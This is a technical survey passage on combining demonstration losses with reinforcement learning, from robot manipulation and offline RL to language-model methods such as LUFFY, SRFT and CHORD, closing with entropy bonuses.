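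$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\sum_{(s,a)\in D_{\text{demo}}}w_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

$$w_k=\lambda_0\lambda_1^k\max A,\qquad\lambda_0=0.1,\quad\lambda_1=0.95.$$

In the second line, $k$ counts training iterations and $\max A$ is the largest advantage among the policy's own recent actions. The ideal weight for each demonstrated action is its own advantage, but estimating that would take extra trials. The formula is instead based on the assumption that demonstrated actions start out at least as good as the policy's and lose this lead during training.

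If the largest advantage is always 10, a demonstrated action starts with a weight of 1.0, which halves about every 13.5 iterations. The weight falls to 0.21 after 30 iterations and 0.006 after 100. It would be about 0.07 at iteration 52, when the policy for moving an object to a target reached a 90% success rate.

The table shows the number of iterations to reach 90% success, with the equivalent hours of robot time in parentheses. The runs with demonstrations received a reward only for completing the task. Without demonstrations, that reward was enough only for the pen task, which took 2,900 iterations, so the runs in the last column used hand-designed rewards for partial progress.

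| Task | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 52 (5.8) | 880 (98) |
| Hammer a nail | 55 (6.1) | 448 (50) |
| Open a door | 42 (4.7) | 146 (16.2) |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 30 (3.3) | 864 (96) |

The largest speedup, 29 times for the pen, is misleading because the table leaves out the training needed to produce the demonstrations. People found the pen hard to demonstrate in virtual reality, so the demonstrations came from another policy that had already trained for many iterations on a hand-designed reward. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the added term from the effect of pretraining on the same demonstrations.

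Besides speeding up learning, the demonstrations made policies move more like people and cope better with changes in the object's size or mass. Policies trained on hand-designed rewards moved unnaturally and often failed after such changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the difference to human habits that are hard to write into a reward. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used the method on real robot hands.

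### Imitating only where the critic approves

A fixed imitation loss keeps pulling the policy toward the demonstrations even after it finds something better. Decay removes that pull on a schedule, whether or not the policy has improved. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, let the critic decide separately for each demonstrated action:

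$$L_{BC}=\sum_i\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\|^2\;\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big].$$

The policy $\pi(s)$ outputs a single action, and the first factor is the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one. The second factor, the Q-filter, is 1 if the critic assigns a higher value to the demonstrated action than to the policy's, and 0 otherwise. If the critic assigns 6 to the demonstrated action and 7 to the policy's, the example does not affect the imitation loss.

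With 100 demonstrations and a reward only for a finished stack, the method trained a simulated robot arm to stack three blocks with a 99% success rate. Behavior cloning alone succeeded 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never did. Starting from a cloned policy and then using ordinary reinforcement learning also gave 1%, because updates based on the new, untrained critic destroyed the cloned policy in the first epoch.

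On taller stacks, the agent never succeeded without the imitation loss, even when the reward counted each block and the agent still had the demonstrations in memory. It would place one more block and stop, since another attempt might knock over the blocks already in place. Adding the imitation loss as an auxiliary loss made the agent continue instead of stopping early, which was safe under the reward but not what the designers wanted.

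The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. It sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on taller stacks, where Nair and colleagues ran only one or two random seeds per method. *SCAPE* (2021) reports that the filter's abrupt switching can make gradients oscillate, although it also notes that developers have no clear way to choose how fast a weight should decay. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), where a cloned policy supplied the actions to imitate, the filter did worse than a smoothly decreasing weight. The paper suggests that the abrupt switch and the critic's early mistakes were responsible.

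*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance to the filter, so the policy stops imitating a demonstrated action only when the critic assigns a clearly higher value to the policy's own action. With a tolerance of 10%, the policy still imitates a demonstrated action valued at 9.5 when its own action is valued at 10. This makes the filter less sensitive to small errors in the critic, but large errors can still cause it to discard good demonstrations.

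### TD3+BC for fixed logs

Offline reinforcement learning uses almost the same loss to keep the policy near actions whose results the critic has seen. Fujimoto and Gu started with TD3, an algorithm that trains the policy to maximize $Q(s,\pi(s))$. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, TD3 already reduces overestimation by training two critics and using the smaller estimate. Fujimoto and Gu added a behavior cloning term and named the result TD3+BC:

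$$\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

For a single logged action $a$ in one dimension, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(s)=a+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\pi(s)}.$$

The policy therefore departs from the logged action in proportion to the critic's slope, and $\lambda$ determines how far it goes. If actions range from −1 to 1, the cloning term can never exceed 4 in one dimension. The value term has no such limit, because it grows with the reward. Fujimoto and Gu corrected for this by dividing by the average size of $Q$:

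$$\lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i|Q(s_i,a_i)|},\qquad\alpha=2.5.$$

They computed this average on each minibatch and did not differentiate through it. If the average size of $Q$ is 10 and the slope of $Q$ is 2, then $\lambda=0.25$ and the policy moves 0.25 away from the logged action. The next table shows what happens if a developer expresses the same rewards in different units.

| Reward units | Average size of $Q$ | Slope of $Q$ | Movement with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.25 | Movement with the normalized $\lambda$ |
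|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Original | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 25, beyond the allowed range | 0.25 |

With a fixed $\lambda$, the first policy would almost copy the logged actions, and the last would go to the edge of the allowed range. The normalization makes the balance independent of the reward's units, but adding a constant to every reward still changes it. In a task with no fixed end, such a constant raises every $Q$ by the same amount and doesn't change the slopes. If it raised the average from 10 to 100, the policy would move only 0.025, even though the differences in value between actions would be the same as before.

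Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a benchmark with logged data from three simulated walking or running robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives average scores across the three robots for behavior cloning, TD3+BC and Fisher-BRC, which was one of the best methods at the time.

| Source of the log | Behavior cloning | TD3+BC | Fisher-BRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.2 | 7.5 | 14.7 |
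| Partly trained policy | 26.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Training history of the partly trained policy | 20.9 | 33.3 | 40.5 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 56.4 | 103.7 | 96.8 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 107.9 | 99.7 |

TD3+BC and Fisher-BRC had nearly equal total scores over all 15 logs, at 979.3 and 974.6, but TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes while Fisher-BRC took just over two hours. TD3+BC outperformed behavior cloning by the most when the log contained competent but imperfect behavior. When the log contained random behavior, the cloning term kept the policy close to poor actions. Without that term, TD3 did poorly on every log except some of the random ones. Values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 worked about equally well, while 1 and 4 lowered scores on some tasks.

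Even policies with high average scores were unreliable, with scores that varied widely between episodes and between evaluations near the end of training. Every offline method that Fujimoto and Gu tested had this problem, but ordinary TD3, which trained by interacting with the simulator, did not. They suspect that the offline policies generalize poorly to states outside the logged data.

TD3+BC became a standard baseline. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept its structure and added design choices from later work to produce ReBRAC. ReBRAC also did well when agents kept training by interacting with the environment after learning from logged data. The paper emphasizes how much seemingly minor design choices matter, so differences between offline methods may come as much from these choices as from the form of the imitation loss.

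### Skills that disappear before an agent needs them

Forgetting can hurt the very task an agent is training on. Baker and colleagues pretrained a Minecraft policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, trained it further on videos of the early game, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent earned rewards for each item along the way, from logs to diamonds. To preserve skills it would need only later, such as smelting iron, they added the loss

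$$L=\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pre}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by a factor of 0.9995 per iteration, halving about every 1,400 iterations. A high coefficient that never decayed would have prevented the agent from fully optimizing the reward.

With the KL loss, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, the agent obtained only early items (logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables), and its progress stalled after 100,000 of the 1.3 million episodes. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills while practicing earlier ones.

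The KL loss may also have helped by limiting large, harmful updates while the value function was still untrained. Without this loss, the agent failed even to collect logs at the standard learning rate, so Baker and colleagues tried five rates and reported the best. A badly chosen rate therefore does not fully explain the result, but each setting was trained only once.

The KL loss replaced the usual entropy bonus. When the agent assigns the same value to all its actions, an entropy bonus pushes it toward random keystrokes, while the KL loss pushes it toward what human players usually do. In a game with so many possible actions and so few rewards, imitating human players is much more likely to produce useful behavior.

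Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied the same kind of forgetting in three environments. They divided a task into states near the start and states the agent reaches only after making progress. While the agent practices near the start, it can lose skills it needs later, and it may have to relearn them when it gets there.

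Behavior cloning and kickstarting are retention losses that can use the same formula, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_*$ is the pretrained policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy. Behavior cloning averages it over stored states from pretraining, while kickstarting averages it over states the current policy visits. Which one works better depends on what the pretrained policy can already do.

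In the dungeon game NetHack, a policy pretrained to imitate a strong rule-based program scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. Kickstarting, which trains the new policy to imitate the pretrained one on newly visited states, raised the score above 10,000, and behavior cloning came second. Imitation on these new states did no harm because the pretrained policy was already reasonably good.

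In a sequence of four robot tasks, by contrast, the pretrained policy could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, while with the behavior cloning loss, the agent completed all four tasks 80% of the time. Kickstarting failed because it made the agent imitate the pretrained policy on the first two tasks, which the policy had never learned. The pattern was the same in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, when pretraining covered only the later rooms.

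Even in NetHack, kickstarting had a weakness. Some levels deep in the dungeon contain box-pushing puzzles, which bring no immediate reward but give access to useful equipment. The agent never reached these levels early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting had no puzzle states to train on and could not preserve the skill. Behavior cloning kept training the agent on the puzzles because its stored states included them. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that either loss can hold back an agent whose pretrained policy is poor. They did not test models with more than a billion parameters.

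### What carries over to RLHF

Like kickstarting, the standard KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses from the current policy, but it uses the opposite direction of KL. Replaying old text resembles the behavior cloning loss on stored states. The result on the NetHack puzzles therefore fits the InstructGPT result, where replay protected reading comprehension better than a stronger KL penalty did. The comparison with games is weaker for ordinary RLHF, where the developer supplies the prompts, so a model cannot lose access to one kind of prompt by doing badly on another. A language model that carries out long tasks is closer to the NetHack agent, since it has to complete the early steps before it can practice the later ones.

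RLHF must also balance the reward against imitation, but dividing by the average size of the reward would be a poor choice because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would weaken the reward-driven term without changing any preference. GRPO avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation.

In offline RL, errors outside the data can arise in the critic, which may overrate an action that the agent never gets to try. In RLHF, they can arise in the reward model, which usually stays fixed during training and can overrate responses unlike those people compared. The policy samples fresh responses, and their scores can correct the value function, if there is one, but they don't reveal the reward model's errors because the reward model itself produces the scores. An imitation term might keep the policy away from overrated responses, as might deliberately lowering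 the scores of unfamiliar ones. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined a learned reward with an imitation term before InstructGPT did, using Hester and colleagues' method, including its margin loss.

Decay and filtering are harder to transfer to RLHF because both depend on the reward being more reliable than the demonstrations. That was a reasonable assumption for a robot whose reward recorded whether a nail was in the board. In RLHF, however, policies tend to overoptimize the reward late in training, when a decaying demonstration term has lost most of its weight.

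A filter based on the reward model could fail in the same situation. The imagined reward model with a bonus for every word scored a repetitive 300-word answer above a complete 100-word one. If the policy writes the long answer and the demonstrator writes the short one, the filter discards the demonstration even though its gold reward is higher. Developers who use demonstrations to limit reward exploitation therefore have reason to keep the weight above zero and to choose examples by a measure other than the reward they are optimizing.

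## Adding a supervised loss on demonstrations to language model training

Researchers in translation and summarization combined a supervised loss with a reward before anyone trained a language model by RLHF. The same human-written translation or summary served as both the demonstration to imitate and the reference for computing the reward.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that learned first from human translations alone and then from a mixed objective:

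$$O_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha\,O_{\text{ML}}+O_{\text{RL}},\qquad\alpha=0.017.$$

Here $O_{\text{ML}}$ is the log-likelihood of the human translation and $O_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward. The reward measured how many sequences of one to four tokens the model's translation shared with the human one. The likelihood term was meant to stabilize training. The two terms have different scales, so the likelihood term contributes more to the objective than its tiny coefficient suggests. If each token of a 20-token translation has probability 0.5, the log-likelihood is −13.9, while the reward never exceeds 1. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a version with weights of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.

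Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had a further reason to mix the two. Their reward was ROUGE, which measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. They warned that a model could raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries. They expected the likelihood term to help because it trains the model to predict human sentences word by word. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives the average scores from their human evaluation:

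| Training objective | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced higher ROUGE scores than the mixed objective but much less readable summaries. This is an early case in which a proxy reward gave higher scores to worse text and adding a supervised loss helped. The result may not carry over to RLHF. ROUGE largely fails to measure fluency, which a model can learn from human summaries, whereas a reward model can have errors that demonstrations do little to correct.

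### Four recent methods

Recent work on mathematical reasoning uses demonstrations mainly for exploration. If every response to a problem is wrong, GRPO gets no reward-driven gradient from that problem.

ByteDance's VAPO needs no outside demonstrations. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, add a supervised loss on the policy's own correct answers:

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+0.1\,L_{\text{NLL}},$$

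where $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answers in the batch. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The average score over 32 attempts was 60 with this loss and 54 without it. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so the difference is probably not noise. Some of VAPO's other changes to PPO mattered much more. Without pretraining the value function, for instance, the score was 11.

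The added loss gives rare successes more weight because it averages only over tokens in correct answers, while the PPO loss averages over every token in the batch. If tokens in correct answers make up 2% of the batch, the added loss has about the same effect as raising each of their advantages by $0.1/0.02=5$. If every answer is correct, it raises the advantages by only 0.1. The added loss can't help with a problem that the policy never solves.

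*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) uses solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, as demonstrations. Its method, LUFFY, puts one demonstration into a GRPO group with seven of the policy's own responses. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. If all seven policy responses are wrong, the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875. If six are right, its advantage is 0.125, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The policy therefore imitates the demonstration less as it learns to solve the problem.

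LUFFY also has to correct for the fact that another model wrote the demonstration. The usual correction divides the policy's probability for each token by the other model's probability. Yan and colleagues set the latter to 1 for convenience, which gives each demonstrated token a weight equal to $p$, the policy's own probability for it. The policy then mostly reinforced tokens it already favored. Its entropy fell faster than under reinforcement learning alone, and its early lead disappeared. They corrected this by replacing $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability to

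$$w(p)=\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}.$$

For a token with probability 0.01, the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.083. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) compared constants of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 when reproducing LUFFY and also chose 0.1.

Yan and colleagues also tried adding an ordinary supervised loss to reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination averaged 40.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 50.1 for LUFFY. The policy learned to produce responses as long as the demonstrations, so sampling took a lot of compute. Training took 133 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 77 for LUFFY.

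Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, keep the mixed groups and add a supervised loss on the same demonstrations. Its weight depends on the policy's entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H}.$$

The weight on the supervised loss is 0.37 at an entropy of 0.3 and 0.11 at an entropy of 1.5, so the policy imitates the demonstrations less when it is uncertain. Replacing the formula for this weight with a constant of 1 lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.1 to 55.1. But the formula never gives a weight above 0.5, so the constant may have done worse because it was too large. A constant near the formula's typical value would have been a better test of whether the weight should depend on entropy.

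In a preliminary experiment with the same base model that Yan and colleagues used, Fu and colleagues found that adding the two losses with equal weight did better than reinforcement learning alone. This contradicts Yan and colleagues' result. Differences in coefficients or learning rates might explain the disagreement, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, keep the supervised loss separate. Their method, CHORD, uses the loss

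$$L=(1-\mu)L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

In one version, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there. The other version keeps $\mu$ fixed, for example at 0.1, and multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives that token. This weight is largest when $p = 0.5$.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 demonstrations and 20,000 separate problems for reinforcement learning. The table shows scores on three mathematics tests and on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows the average length of responses to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's own solutions averaged 6,132 tokens.

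| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Supervised, one pass | 42.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 28.0 | 9,966 |
| Supervised, best checkpoint | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 8,442 |
| Best checkpoint, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
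| CHORD, token weight | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

Without the token weight, fixed $\mu$ values of 0.1 and 0.5 hurt performance, and 0.02 gave no significant improvement over GRPO alone. CHORD scored only about one point higher than supervised training followed by GRPO on each AIME test, which is less than one question is worth. Its lead on MMLU-Pro was larger, but only with the token weight. With a decaying $\mu$ instead, the policy scored lower on MMLU-Pro than with GRPO alone.

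### A large gradient from an improbable token

The effect of a token weight is easiest to see on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the derivative of the supervised loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability minus its target probability. The target is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token. A gradient step therefore raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

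Suppose the policy gives "So" a probability of 0.9 as the next word of a solution, and "Wait" a probability of 0.001. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples "So" and the finished response has an advantage of 0.5. The upward push on the logit for "So" is

$$0.5\times(1-0.9)=0.05.$$

A demonstration with the same opening continues with "Wait". The supervised loss pushes the logit for "Wait" up by $1-0.001=0.999$, about 20 times as much. It also pushes the logit for "So" down by 0.9, which is much more than the reward pushes it up.

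The weight $p(1-p)$ shrinks the loss on this token by a factor of about 1,000. The supervised loss now pushes "Wait" up by 0.001 and "So" down by 0.0009, so the push from the reward on "So" is more than 50 times as large as the opposing one. A coefficient of 0.05 on the whole supervised loss would have reduced the push on "Wait" to 0.05, but it would have weakened the loss by the same factor on tokens to which the policy already gives a reasonable probability.

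The next table compares the upward push on a demonstrated token under different weights. The LUFFY column leaves out the demonstration's advantage, which multiplies the push.

| Policy's probability $p$ | No weight | Weight $p$ | LUFFY | CHORD, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.23 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

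In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues started with the weight $p$ and strengthened the push on rare tokens, while in CHORD, Zhang, Xie and colleagues started with no weight and weakened that push. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that entropy collapsed with the weight $p$ and rose sharply with no weight. CHORD's additional factor of $1-p$ reduces the push on tokens that the policy already expects.

A token may be improbable because the demonstrator has an unusual style, or because the policy lacks the knowledge that the demonstration should teach. Xie, Ban and colleagues point out that the weight $p$ treats both cases alike, a drawback shared by any weight that shrinks with $p$. They reduce the target probability of the improbable token and assign the remaining probability to a mixture of the policy's own distribution and a teacher model's. Their method did better than other supervised methods across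 ten combinations of models and reasoning datasets. None of those runs included a reward, and the method requires the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

### Comparison with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

A simple alternative to adding a demonstration loss is to finish training on the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that several papers had underestimated how well this works because of errors in widely used training software.

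The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, a program can split a batch into several smaller ones and add up their gradients. In one memory-saving configuration, DeepSpeed silently passed only the first small batch's gradient to the optimizer. A second error, in OpenRLHF, gave tokens unequal weights. Correcting both raised supervised training's average score across six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed error had weakened only the baselines.

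Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same demonstrations as Yan and colleagues. The table gives average scores on the same six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

SRFT had the best published score of the five mixed methods considered, at 53.2. Fu and colleagues avoided the software errors, but their learning rate for supervised training was ten times lower, which also weakened their baseline. SRFT kept a small lead on three tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against the two-stage method's 59.9.

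The difference was larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on less mathematics. On five benchmarks, the two-stage method scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. After the supervised stage, the policy already earned about 60% of the possible reward on training problems, while LUFFY never reached 30%, so reinforcement learning in the two-stage method had many successes to reinforce. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the two-stage method scored 55.6 on Qwen and used about half as much computation as LUFFY.

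These results are strong evidence against the published claims for mixing, but they do not rule out that mixing helps. Limozin and colleagues ran their own version of LUFFY only once, and it scored lower than the original. They took SRFT's scores from its paper. They did not test CHORD, which starts from an instruction-following model and uses far fewer demonstrations. The comparison also did not include adding a demonstration loss after a properly trained supervised stage, which is what an RLHF developer would usually consider.

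Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics with checkable answers, not from rewards based on human preferences. CHORD also scored slightly higher overall than GRPO alone at software tool use (78.5 against 77.1). On medical questions without a definite answer, it earned a higher reward than reinforcement learning alone, but the judge was imperfect, so this does not establish that its answers were better.

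For now, the two-stage method is the sensible default. A demonstration loss during reinforcement learning is worth trying if the policy still fails completely on some prompts after the supervised stage, or gradually loses something it learned from the demonstrations.

### Choosing the data and weights

Demonstrations should be correct and, when possible, resemble the policy's own writing. Yan and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers and those longer than 8,192 tokens, which left about half the original set. Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 with ones from a weaker model whose style was closer to the policy's. Methods that relied heavily on imitation could gain more from the weaker model's demonstrations. A developer choosing between demonstrators can first measure the probability the policy assigns to each one's responses.

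LUFFY and SRFT need demonstrations for the same prompts used in reinforcement learning, because they compare demonstrations with sampled responses within one group. CHORD doesn't, so it can use demonstrations for prompts that have no reliable reward. Sharing prompts makes it possible to detect where the policy needs help, but it also makes the supervised and reinforcement learning gradients more likely to conflict.

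In the CHORD experiments, a decaying coefficient worked better than a fixed one when the supervised loss had no token weight. With the weight $p(1-p)$, a fixed coefficient of 0.1 worked well. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried setting the coefficient $\mu$ to a threshold minus the average reward, with a minimum of zero, so that imitation would stop as the policy improved. This worked but needed a lot of tuning, and in RLHF it would depend on an accurate reward.

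The averaging rule determines how much long demonstrations count. If a batch contains one demonstration of 6,000 tokens and another of 300, averaging over all tokens gives the long one 95% of the weight. Averaging each demonstration first gives them equal weight, so each token in the short one counts 20 times as much. Averaging over tokens suits long reasoning, where every step may matter. For a collection of ordinary conversations, averaging by demonstration keeps long answers from dominating. The software should apply the chosen rule across the whole batch. OpenRLHF mistakenly averaged within each small batch and then averaged the results, which gave extra weight to tokens in small batches with little text.

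Some methods train on demonstrations only when the policy fails. As Limozin and colleagues explain, HPT trains on the demonstration if all the policy's responses to a prompt are wrong and otherwise uses GRPO. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on problems the policy hasn't solved. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* instead gradually reduces the supervised coefficient as the policy's success rate rises. In RLHF, a reward model gives scores instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the developer would have to choose which scores count as failure.

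Another option is to give the policy the beginning of a demonstration and let it write the rest. Prefix-RFT does this and also trains the policy on the demonstrated opening. *Reuse your FLOPs* also conditions reinforcement learning on openings from other sources. The policy starts from a point it might never have reached on its own, and it can then be rewarded for any good ending, including one the demonstrator didn't write.

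### Failures and their signs

A policy can copy a demonstrator's style without gaining its skill. The clearest sign of this is a sudden change in length or favorite phrases without a gain in accuracy. After one supervised pass, the Qwen model in the CHORD experiments wrote 15 times as much as before, and more than DeepSeek-R1, but its AMC and AIME 2024 scores fell. The damage may be temporary. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, the supervised model scored 24.6% on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions, which is no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score to 40.6%, which suggests that the supervised stage had hidden the model's scientific knowledge without erasing it.

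When the two gradients conflict, the reward drops early in training or stays below that of a run without demonstrations. An early drop alone is not a reason to stop, since CHORD with a decaying $\mu$ recovered from one and LUFFY's reward also started lower. The developer can check for conflict by computing both gradients on a few batches and measuring the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is persistently negative, the two terms' updates partly cancel. If the supervised gradient is also much larger, its largest contributions probably come from improbable tokens, and weighting the loss per token should help more than reducing its coefficient.

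The average reward can keep rising while the policy settles on fewer kinds of answer, so a loss of diversity can be hard to see from it. A policy trained on LUFFY's mixed objective without its special weight learned quickly at first but ended up no better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A fall in entropy is an early warning of lost diversity, but sampling many responses to the same prompts and counting the different approaches is more informative, because a policy can vary its wording while using the same method.

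A supervised loss can also hold the policy near the demonstrator's level. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The demonstrator's earns a reward of 0.8, and a better one earns 1.0. If the policy gives the demonstrated response with probability $q$, and the supervised loss has a fixed weight $\lambda$, it maximizes

$$0.8q+1.0(1-q)+\lambda\log q.$$

The best value is $q=\lambda/0.2$, up to a maximum of 1. The policy therefore gives the worse response 10% of the time with $\lambda=0.02$, half the time with $\lambda=0.1$, and always with $\lambda$ at 0.2 or above. The experiments with LUFFY, SRFT and CHORD could not detect such a limit on performance, because the policies were far weaker than their demonstrators. A developer whose policy is nearly as good as its demonstrators can test for this limit by continuing training from the same checkpoint with and without the supervised loss.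 If human raters prefer the responses from the run without it, the loss is limiting the policy.

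## Adding an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, needs no demonstrations or old text. For a response of $T$ tokens, a typical bonus is

$$\lambda_{\text{ent}}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain choice has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two tokens has 0.69. If $p_a$ is the probability of token $a$ and $z_a$ is its logit, the gradient is

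$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_a}=p_a\,(-\log p_a-H_t).$$

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. Tokens that are more surprising than average gain, and the rest lose.

### Why developers add one

Williams and Peng added an entropy bonus to a policy-gradient method in 1991. Schulman and colleagues later made it an optional part of PPO, giving it a weight of 0.01 in Atari games and leaving it out for simulated robots.

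A policy learns by comparing its own samples, so it stops learning when they are all alike. Suppose GRPO draws eight responses to a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time. On average, all eight are correct in 92% of groups, and those groups produce no reward-driven gradient. The same happens when the policy has settled on a wrong answer, which is the case that worries developers. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without entropy control, the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy.

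The main early RLHF recipes had no separate entropy bonus. Ziegler and colleagues, the later work on summaries, and InstructGPT all relied on the KL penalty, which contains an entropy term. GRPO's original objective has no bonus either. Interest in entropy bonuses revived when developers began training models on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks of correctness. Many of them dropped the KL penalty, which also removed its entropy term. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes reasoning models trained without a KL loss because the loss limited gains late in training. Nearly all the evidence on entropy bonuses in language models comes from training with verifiable rewards.

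### Why a uniform bonus suits language models poorly

A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, and at most positions only a few of them make sense. Suppose the policy is certain of the next token, and an update moves 1% of the probability to other tokens. If it all goes to one plausible alternative, entropy rises from 0 to 0.06 nats. If it spreads evenly over 100,000 unlikely tokens, entropy rises to

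$$-0.99\ln0.99-0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{100{,}000}\approx0.17.$$

The bonus for the useless change is three times as large. If the change happens at every position, a 500-token response has a $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, chance of containing none of the unlikely tokens. A policy could have the same average entropy if it were certain at three out of four positions and split evenly between two sensible words at the fourth.

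The gradient on any single unlikely token is tiny, but a network computes all its logits from the same internal vector, so one change can raise thousands of them together. For example, the leading token at some position might have 98% of the probability, a plausible alternative 1%, and 100,000 unlikely tokens might share the last 1% equally. Raising the logits of all the unlikely tokens together would then increase entropy about 3.6 times as fast as raising the alternative's logit by the same amount.

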